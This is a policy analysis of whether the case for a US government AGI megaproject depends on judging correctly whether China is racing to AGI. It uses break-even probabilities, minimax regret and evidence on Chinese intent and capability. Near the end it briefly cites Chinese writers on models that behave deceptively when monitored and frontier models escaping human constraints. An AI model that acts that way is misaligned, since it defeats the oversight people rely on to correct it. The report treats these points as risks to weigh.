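# How Much the Case for a US AGI Megaproject Depends on Judging China Correctly

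## The proposal and the claim about China behind it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Private companies lead the work on such systems in the United States, but since 2024 there have been prominent calls for the government to take over by leading and funding a crash programme to reach AGI before any other country. This report calls a programme of this kind a "megaproject". Advocates usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, and usually justify it by saying that China is racing to reach AGI first.

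In this report, China is "racing" only if it seeks to reach AGI before the United States and has the means to do so or come close. It would not be racing if its government wanted AGI badly but could not get the chips, or if it had excellent laboratories but its leaders mainly wanted cheap AI in factories. Intent and capability need separate evidence, but people who argue about China often treat evidence of one as proof of the other.

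If the claim about China is wrong, the case for a megaproject is weaker. How much weaker depends on what its advocates argued.

### From an essay to an official recommendation

The idea of a US government AGI project had circulated in Silicon Valley for years. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure such a project, it reached the mainstream in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long manifesto called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks literal nationalisation is possible, but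 he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud companies.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction and not a recommendation, which is a little hard to believe, since he also calls the project the only sane option. His claim about a Chinese AGI programme is a prediction too. He thinks that by the time the US government recognises what is at stake, China will probably have done the same and launched a formidable effort of its own.

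Five months later, the proposal appeared in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the Commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The Commission monitors both China and the executive branch, as commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. It holds hearings and makes recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. The report of 19 November 2024 contained 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, and the first asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission also wanted Congress to grant broad multiyear contracting authority, which readers highlighted in the forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*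 (2024). It gave the Pentagon a part in securing priority for the project. So the Commission, like Aschenbrenner, wanted a publicly funded project carried out by contractors.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, justified the proposal by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this, and he published his findings in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found summaries of China's wish to lead the world in AI and make its industry resilient to American restrictions, but neither is an attempt to build AGI.

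Lovely also found technical mistakes in the Commission's report. It refers to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. The recommendation's definition of AGI is muddled. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half roughly matches AGI as defined above, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so the definition doesn't make clear when the programme would be finished.

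The mistakes reflect badly on the Commission's grasp of the technology, but they have no bearing on what Beijing is doing. The missing evidence is more damaging to the claim about China. The Commission offered a general judgement, quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the lead varying from one technology to another. That judgement is about capability across many fields, not about whether anyone in Beijing has decided to pursue AGI. But the Commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns into a classified annex, so a thin public case does not prove that the commissioners had no evidence. Lovely's finding leaves Helberg's claim unsupported in public but does not show that it is false, and Lovely says outright that he is not asserting that China is not racing.

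### What became of the recommendation

A year later the AGI programme was gone from the public list. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and those related to AI concern other things, such as tracking advanced chips, renting computing power to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them the chips, and a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. The eighth recommendation may or may not concern AGI, because the list refers only to a classified annex on "advanced technology competition" with China. In the executive summary of USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), the same item is second among the ten that the commissioners considered most important.

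The Commission's 2025 list also calls for a national goal of quantum leadership by 2030. In making that recommendation, the Commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. This is more candid than the treatment of AGI the year before, because the commissioners label the presumption as one. But the presumption would be hard to disprove, since a rival that conceals everything looks the same from outside as a rival that is doing nothing.

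USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from the silicon wafer to the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), are security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses and a rule requiring chip exporters to certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The summary does not mention an AGI programme. A news summary of 30 recommendations can leave things out, but a reporter would probably have mentioned a proposal on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

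The Commission seems to have let the AGI proposal lapse, at least in public, although its membership is largely the same. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, who discussed the AGI recommendation with Axios (2025) that February, are now its chair and vice-chair, but the recent appearances that USCC lists for its members are mostly about chips and export controls. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), by one of the Commission's own analysts, describes a China that has gone "all in" on open models and wide adoption.

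### How far the United States has gone

The programme that sounds most like a megaproject is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes America as in a race for dominance in AI. Its instructions are more modest. The Department of Energy is to build a computing platform on top of federal scientific data, train models for particular sciences, and apply them to at least twenty problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, all subject to funding from Congress. The programme does not include building AGI. Its stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

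The Genesis Mission's budget is also far below the trillions Aschenbrenner spoke of. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts the effort at $5 billion, or one two-hundredth of a single trillion, with several agencies contributing. By October 2026 the first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in that title is now the administration's term for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and does not mean superintelligence as defined above.

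Washington's dealings with the companies that do build frontier models, the most capable ones, have moved faster. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government sees top models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how far the practice has moved from the voluntary wording. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the president on 29 September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding safety bills (Lau, Frame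 and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The table ranks these measures by how much the government leads and funds them, and adds the two forms a real megaproject might take.

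| Step | What the government does | Who builds frontier models | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | Controls chip exports, funds research, buys products | Private companies | In place |
| Voluntary accord | Obtains safety promises from company heads | Private companies | Signed in September 2026 |
| Access before release | Sees new models early and can, in practice, hold them back | Private companies | In use since June 2026 |
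| Genesis Mission | Leads and funds AI for science | Private companies | Running since November 2025 |
| Megaproject through contractors | Leads and funds a programme to reach AGI first | Merged laboratories under government direction | Proposed |
| Nationalised megaproject | Employs the researchers directly | The state | Raised only as a possibility |

Genesis ranks high because the government runs and funds it, but that placement is debatable. Genesis gives Washington no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic builds, whereas the Commerce Department has already taken two models off the market. If the ranking measured government power over frontier AI, access before release would rank above Genesis.

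Either way, what exists is far from what the fifth row describes. Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way somewhere between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast has not failed yet, but the government has announced no programme to build AGI. From here on, "not building" means that private companies carry on at a pace they largely choose themselves, which in September 2026 included choosing to go slower, while the government watches and occasionally intervenes. American companies might well reach AGI first without a megaproject, so comparing a megaproject with standing still would make the megaproject look better than it is.

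### Which reasons depend on China

Advocates give several reasons for a megaproject, not all of which depend on the claim that China is racing. Winning is the obvious one that does. Aschenbrenner wants a government project so that the democracies beat the authoritarian powers to AGI, with enough of a lead to handle the dangers that follow. If no authoritarian power is trying to reach AGI first, or none could come close, private companies would probably give the democracies that lead anyway.

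Security is a less obvious case. Aschenbrenner argues that China can simply steal the weights of American models, that no private company could keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that this alone is almost enough to justify a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts more bluntly that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. China is the chief suspect, but a country can steal models without racing to build AGI. Lohn (2026) testified to the Commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently and were now growing. The motives he listed were that leading models help with hacking, that the companies hold thousands of newly discovered software flaws, and that a government that wanted to know what Anthropic's Mythos could do would have to steal it, because outsiders could not test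 it. Any capable intelligence service would have these motives, and China would have them even if nobody in Beijing had ever thought about AGI. Aschenbrenner worries about North Korea as well.

Theft complicates the estimate of China. If China's leaders already want to race but lack the capability, a stolen model could provide it, and the country could start racing quite suddenly.

The remaining arguments are about American companies. Aschenbrenner doubts that start-ups under commercial pressure will take enough care with systems they may be unable to control, and he thinks it absurd for an unelected chief executive to command what he believes would be the most powerful weapon in existence. A reader can accept both points and still believe that China has no AGI programme.

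Security, safety and public control are reasons to guard and supervise the work, but not obviously reasons to hurry it. Tighter rules, government help with laboratory security, or a slower public project might serve them just as well, and Aschenbrenner himself concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. He also argues for urgency on the grounds that AI may improve too fast near the end for ordinary regulators to keep up, which could happen whatever China does. That is a reason to have a government that can act quickly, but not a reason to try to reach AGI sooner. The case for a crash programme aimed at being first depends almost entirely on there being a rival to beat, so a misjudgement of China would undo that part of the proposal.

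## The choices, the possible situations and the break-even probability

Washington must decide whether to build the megaproject before it knows whether China is racing. If the case for building depends on having a rival to beat, Washington can make two mistakes. It can build when China is not racing (a false alarm) or not build when China is (a miss).

Doctors often make such choices. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very probable, because the disease is lethal and needs quick action. But they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on the lung, because the treatment is toxic. How probable a disease must be to justify treatment depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and the same is true of how probable it must be that China is racing to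 justify a US megaproject.

### What each mistake costs

The numbers in this example are invented and measure harm in arbitrary units. Suppose a sceptic about the megaproject thinks that a racing China would do 32 units of harm whatever Washington did, for instance through better weapons and higher tension, and that losing the race would do another 100. She puts the chance of losing at 30 per cent without a megaproject and 10 per cent with one, so building it would cut the expected harm from losing from 30 units to 10. But she thinks the megaproject would itself do 8 units of harm if China is racing and 24 if it is not. If China is not racing and Washington does not build, she still expects 10 units of harm from AI that private companies develop at their own pace.

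| The sceptic's total costs (illustration) | China racing | China not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Build the megaproject | 32 + 10 + 8 = 50 | 10 + 24 = 34 |
| Do not build | 32 + 30 = 62 | 10 |

The loss from a mistake is the difference between the two choices in the same column. F, the loss from a false alarm, is the loss from building minus the loss from not building when China is not racing, or 34 − 10 = 24. M, the loss from a miss, is the loss from not building minus the loss from building when China is racing, or 62 − 50 = 12. M is far smaller than the 100-unit loss from losing the race, because American companies might win without a megaproject and might lose with one.

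The 32 units have no effect on M because they appear in both rows of the racing column, so they cancel in the subtraction whatever their size. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that this helps planners, since costs that depend on the situation and not on the decision are often hard to estimate. An analysis of whether to build a megaproject can therefore leave out any harm from a racing China that the megaproject would not change.

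The programme's own harm does not cancel, because it appears only in the top row. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes some of the harms a sceptic would include there: a race leaves less time for alignment (getting AI to act as people intend), draws resources away from safety research, makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and encourages secrecy. An American crash programme could cause much of this by itself, but if China is already racing, much of it may happen anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider this objection to their own case in *Against racing to AGI*, and the sceptic here concedes most of it by putting the harm at 8 units instead of 24.

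Some arguments leave out the danger altogether. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a race that both governments pursue despite knowing the technology is unsafe. Each side treats the risk of extinction as "a fixed condition of the game" because the whole world shares it, while only the winner gets the prize. But Washington may still be able to change a risk that all countries share. If a second crash programme makes catastrophe more likely, the increase belongs in the top row, however many countries would suffer.

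Suppose a hawk agrees with the sceptic about how bad losing would be and how much a megaproject would improve the odds. He differs only in thinking that the programme would do 4 units of harm whether or not China is racing. His F is then 4, and his M is 16, which is the 20 units saved by the lower chance of losing minus the 4 units of harm.

| Extra cost compared with the better choice | China racing | China not racing |
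|---|---|---|
| Build the megaproject | 0 | F (sceptic 24, hawk 4) |
| Do not build | M (sceptic 12, hawk 16) | 0 |

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that China is racing, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is not. Building is a mistake only if China is not racing, so its expected extra cost is (1 − p)F. The expected extra cost of not building is pM. Washington should build if not building has the higher expected extra cost:

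pM > (1 − p)F

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pM > F − pF. Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For the sceptic it is 24/36, or about 0.67, so she should build only if she thinks China is at least twice as likely to be racing as not. For the hawk it is 4/20, or 0.20. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of F to M, so it would not change for either of them if they doubled all their numbers.

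Medicine has used the same formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with M and H with F gives F/(F + M).

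Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula works only if the probability and the outcomes are independent of each other. For China, independence could fail in two ways. First, building might push China into racing, in which case p depends on the choice and the break-even probability needs a correction. Second, if "racing" meant "certain to win unless America builds", p would already include China's chance of winning, and an M that allowed for that chance would count it twice. A China that wants to be first and has the means to come close may still lose, so its chance of winning belongs only in M.

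The formula also assumes that F and M are both positive. If a megaproject did more harm than good even against a racing China, M would be negative, and no estimate of how likely China is to race could justify building. If it did more good than harm even without a rival, F would be negative, and Washington should build regardless of what Beijing was doing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, weigh the advantage of being first against the risks of going faster, which is one way to estimate F and M rather than assume them.

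### Four possible Chinas

"Racing" combines intent and capability, which defence analysts have long multiplied to assess threats. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces this practice to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who defined threat perception as estimated capability times estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either is zero. For AGI, separating the two gives four possible situations, depending on whether China wants to reach AGI first and whether it has the means. The probabilities in the table assume that each condition has a 50% chance of being true and that the two are independent.

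| China is | Probability (illustration) | Possible US mistake | What provocation could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 0.25 | Miss | Little, since China is already racing |
| Willing but unable | 0.25 | False alarm | Make it try harder to get chips or steal models |
| Able but not seeking AGI | 0.25 | False alarm | Start a race quickly |
| Neither | 0.25 | False alarm | Start a race slowly, since China would have to build the means too |

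Holding back would do the most harm if China is both willing and able to build AGI, the only one of the four situations in which it is racing. If China is willing but unable, holding back could do harm later if China acquired the means. Provoking China would do the most harm if it is able but not seeking AGI, because an American crash programme could give it the motive it lacks. The Wire China's judgement that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI" therefore makes a miss less likely, but how dangerous a false alarm would be still depends on which of the other three situations is the real one.

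Aschenbrenner's own account fits the able but uninterested China surprisingly well. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that China could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than America and steal the algorithms it lacked. But he writes about what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so in 2024 he apparently thought it had not yet done so. He expects it to do so anyway, as AI revenues grow and software engineering becomes automated. If he is right, provoking China does little harm because the race is coming regardless. Otherwise, the megaproject might be what prompts Beijing to pursue AGI.

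With these even chances, p is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The hawk's expected extra loss is 0.25 × 16 = 4 if Washington does not build and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if it does, so he should build. The sceptic's is 0.25 × 12 = 3 if Washington does not build and 0.75 × 24 = 18 if it does, so she should not. They reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of China. More intelligence about Beijing might never bring them to agree, because they disagree about how much harm an American programme would do.

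The multiplication is valid only if intent and capability are independent, and they probably aren't. A government that wants AGI will buy chips and build data centres, and one that has excellent laboratories may become more ambitious. Analysts can also create a false link between the two. Yarhi-Milo describes a "capabilities thesis", which holds that states should consider a rival's military capabilities when assessing its intentions. An analyst who applied this to AI could count the same data centre twice, as evidence of capability and of intent.

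If China's willingness and ability tend to go together, p is higher than 0.25. With an even chance of each, p can range from zero, if China is never both willing and able, to 0.5, if it is willing exactly when it is able. Fréchet worked out the general limits in 1951. Even the upper limit is below the sceptic's 0.67, so as long as she accepts the even chances, she can decide against building without knowing how closely willingness and ability are linked. The hawk would change his mind only if p fell below his 0.20, which would require willingness and ability to tend to exclude each other. That seems unlikely.

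### Two shortcuts

People on both sides of the argument often skip the calculation. One shortcut is to argue that even a small chance of such a great danger justifies a megaproject. The best-known precedent comes from Dick Cheney, US vice president at the time of the September 11 attacks. On PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind read out Cheney's reaction to the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Even if the chance was 1 per cent, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

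Aschenbrenner reasons similarly. He admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, then lists its record of repression and says the United States should assume it will face an all-out Chinese AGI effort. Treating p as 1 multiplies F by zero, which removes the harm of a false alarm from the calculation.

ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that a probability below 1 per cent can sometimes justify action of some sort, depending on the consequences. Sending investigators to question a few scientists takes little effort compared with the harm a terrorist nuclear weapon could do. But a 1 per cent chance would justify a megaproject only if M were more than 99 times F. The hawk's M is four times his F. For his break-even probability to fall to 1 per cent with F still at 4, M would have to be 396, so the harm from losing the race would have to be 2,000 units instead of 100.

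An advocate might accept that, since 2,000 may seem modest if a Chinese victory could mean permanent dictatorship over the whole world. But many people who think AI could be that powerful also think that a rushed programme could lead to loss of control, meaning advanced AI acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. That would be at least as bad as permanent dictatorship, so even a small increase in its probability would add a great deal to F. It is hard to see how M could be 99 times F when both include a possible catastrophe. Anyone who claims it is would have to explain why a crash programme would add almost nothing to the risk of loss of control.

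The megaproject can be justified without proof that China is racing. Obsolete comes close to requiring such proof when it complains that the Commission's call for a militarised race rested on "threadbare evidence". Thin evidence is a good reason to lower p, but not to set it to zero. If "proof" means 95 per cent confidence, requiring it is reasonable only if F is at least 19 times M. The sceptic's F is only twice her M, so she should support the megaproject if she comes to believe there is a 70 per cent chance that China is racing.

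Medical researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly preferring a new treatment but a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the theory of hypothesis testing does not justify these figures and that they do not reflect how much patients lose from each mistake. People who demand proof about China similarly default to not building, usually without explaining why wrongly not building would be a much smaller mistake than wrongly building.

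### When the probability is a guess

The break-even rule uses a single value of p, regardless of how well supported that value is. An analyst might estimate 0.25 after years of reading good intelligence, whereas the 0.25 above is a guess that assigns a half to China being willing and a half to its being able, because neither is known. A government ought to be less comfortable acting on the guess, but the rule gives the same result for both. The rule also covers only the situations that someone has thought to list. For example, a Chinese company might pursue AGI without state backing, and it is not obvious which column that belongs in.

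The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the alternative of representing a vague belief as a set of probabilities. Suppose the most anyone can defend is that p lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The sceptic still has her answer because the whole range is below 0.67, but the hawk has none because the range includes his 0.20. Philosophers disagree about whether such vagueness is reasonable. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes Isaac Levi's view that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, and argues against it. Either way, a government cannot suspend judgement about what to do, because putting off the decision means not building for the time being.

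The main method for choosing without a probability is minimax regret. The regret of an option, as Manski defines it, is how far it falls short of the best option in the same situation. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret from building is F, and the largest from not building is M. For the sceptic, F is 24 and M is 12, so she should not build. For the hawk, F is 4 and M is 16, so he should build. Both reach the same answer as they did with p at 0.25, but without any estimate of China.

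With two options and two situations, minimax regret means building whenever M is greater than F, as someone who put p at 0.5 would. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) similarly derives that, in a choice between an existing policy and a new one, minimax regret leads to the same choice as a best guess in the middle of the possible range. The rule ignores evidence about p, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has some. If good intelligence put p at 0.05, the hawk's expected regret would be 3.8 from building and only 0.8 from not building, but he would still build under minimax regret.

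Minimax regret is easily confused with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin compares total losses, so its result can depend on losses that are the same for both options and ought to cancel. In the sceptic's first table, the worst outcome is 50 if Washington builds and 62 if it does not, so under maximin it should build. Subtracting the 32 units of harm that a racing China does either way changes the worst outcomes to 34 and 30, so under maximin it should not build. Minimax regret would give the same answer with or without those 32 units, which a megaproject could not prevent.

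Partial evidence can also lead minimax regret to a worse choice. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) works through a problem in which the losses from the two mistakes are two-thirds and one-third of a unit, the same ratio as the sceptic's 24 and 12. Suppose she learns only that p is at least 0.6. The most she can expect to lose by building falls to 0.4 × 24 = 9.6, while the most she can expect to lose by not building is still 12, so she switches to building. But if p is actually between 0.60 and 0.67, not building is the better choice, and she would have made it without the evidence.

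Another weakness, which Anderson and Zachary emphasise, is that adding an option can change the choice even when nobody chooses the new option. Suppose someone proposes a treaty with China to the hawk. If China is not racing, the treaty would be 15 units better than carrying on as now. If China is racing, it would be 30 units worse than building. The largest regret from the treaty is 30, so he rejects it. But because the treaty is the best option if China is not racing, his regret from building in that situation rises from 4 to 19, while the largest regret from not building is still 16. He should therefore switch to not building because of a treaty he has just rejected. With a definite p, the treaty would not affect the comparison between building and not building. Anderson and Zachary worry that firms bidding for public contracts could exploit this, and opponents of a megaproject could do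 the same by adding a hopeless treaty to the list.

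## Estimating whether China is racing

The hawk should build if the probability that China is racing is above 0.20, and the sceptic only if it is above 0.67. To estimate that probability, an analyst needs evidence of what China's leaders want and what its laboratories can do. The analyst can judge each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if China were racing with how likely it would be if China were not. Xi Jinping would almost certainly give a speech on the importance of AI in either case, so such a speech should not change the estimate much.

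### What the leadership wants

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts that it is. The Believer points out that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The Skeptic replies that the term can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks instead of one. The *People's Daily* explained it that way a couple of months later. The industry ministry included 通用人工智能 in a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the Metaverse, and the projects under that heading were data centres with 1,024 chips each.

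The Believer cites newer evidence. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and that great powers were competing for this high ground. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, within weeks of the company's sudden success. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that Liang got little more from it than another mention of AI Plus, the existing policy of using AI across the economy.

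Some of the Skeptic's evidence is weak too. Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could offer its chatbot to the public, which the Skeptic takes as a sign that Beijing is in no hurry. But the rules delayed a public release, not research, and a government could be strict about chatbots while rushing towards AGI. The Skeptic also cites a vice-premier's promise that China would not join in unrestrained international competition, but China would probably say this even if it were racing.

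ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, mainly because it found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon and no central project to build it. It deliberately left out capability. It said it might change its verdict if the government or major investors pooled resources on a large scale while changing their public tone. The tone has since changed somewhat. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most, whereas ChinaTalk had described it as one priority among many. But Sheehan adds that the leaders do not treat every advance as a step towards AGI, as Americans tend to, and no central AGI project has come to light.

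Official plans are mostly about using AI. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), an article in a Party theory magazine, quotes a passage from the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) that calls for China to use its data, broad industrial base and many possible applications to extend AI Plus, raise productivity and improve government. The quoted passage does not mention AGI. Yang writes that people want technology that extends human abilities, not a separate kind of mind, and he hopes China can avoid the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity. But he also praises the Chinese state's ability to concentrate national resources on long and risky research, which the leaders could use if they decided to pursue AGI.

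Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the same priorities in companies. Chinese developers compete to make models efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build AI into cars, phones and robots. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This is weak evidence against racing. A country trying to reach AGI first would have reason to keep its best models to itself, but a country that is behind may give models away to win users and cut into the leaders' income.

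Brookings attributes the Chinese approach partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. So China's leaders may be emphasizing deployment because they do not want AGI, or because they want it but cannot get enough computing power.

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls for slower development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The commentary in Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) interprets Chen's essay as mainly about keeping the Party in control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. China would refuse to slow down if it were racing, but it might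 also refuse if it only wanted automated factories or suspected that a pause would preserve America's lead.

### Who says there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that American actors created the story of a race to AGI. ChinaTalk gives examples of such claims, including OpenAI's statement that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's warning of an "AI arms race". An American AI company may get lighter regulation or more public support if Washington believes in a race, so it has a reason to claim there is one whether or not China is racing. Such statements should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether it is.

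Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to discount American claims about a race, but it cannot show that China is not racing, because people who benefit from a claim are sometimes right about it.

In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) also objects to talk of a race, but because it obscures how differently China approaches AI. Since Deng Xiaoping's reforms, he explains, Chinese governments have treated science as the main engine of development, while the Party has kept tight control over society. A government with that history would probably spend heavily on AI even if it were not pursuing AGI, so heavy spending alone is also weak evidence that China is racing.

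### What the companies want

The companies are much more open about AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Thompson reports that Liang was just as committed in May 2026 at a closed investor meeting whose transcript later leaked. Private remarks are usually better evidence than public ones, although founders have reasons to sound ambitious to investors too. The head of the start-up Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the best current AI is far from AGI.

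Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, also calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. He says that because wages make up about half of the world's output, AI that could do more than 80 per cent of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. Wu's goal does not require a race, because Alibaba could make a great deal of money from that industry without reaching AGI before the Americans.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that he is an outlier in thinking Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe. But he says they see themselves as "fast followers" that plan to build on the hard work they expect American laboratories to do on alignment and security. A company with that strategy wants to be close behind the leader but may not want to take the lead itself.

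Chinese developers have also begun to talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, discussed it in March at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum, before an audience that included major policymakers. She said that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that there was now a practical way to achieve it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

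Many Chinese researchers' views of how AGI will arrive complicate the evidence on deployment. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect it to emerge slowly, as machines learn from the physical world, rather than suddenly through self-improving software. If they are right, robots and smart factories are a route to AGI, and the different race that Brookings describes may be a slower version of the same race. But a slow race would also give Washington less reason for a crash programme.

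Some academics want the state to do more. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, calls AGI the commanding height of the industries of the future in *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026), whose title urges China to explore its own path to AGI. He admits that China is behind the world's best and asks for stronger guidance from the central government. Tang also founded Zhipu, which might benefit from such support. He would have less reason to ask if a large state programme were already under way, unless it were kept secret from him.

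Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, is more cautious. In the *Guangming Daily* article *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, he argues that society should want AGI only if people can observe it, trace its actions and constrain it. He doubts that developers can build it first and add the safeguards later. He writes "AGI" in Latin letters next to the Chinese term and discusses models that behave deceptively when they detect monitoring, so he clearly does not mean a chatbot with many uses. The term's ambiguity, which helped the Skeptic explain away the Politburo's wording in 2023, is less of an obstacle in 2026.

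### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an article on international AI governance, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The passage that has attracted most of the attention warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter piece on 27 November, so the editors probably don't consider it a mistake.

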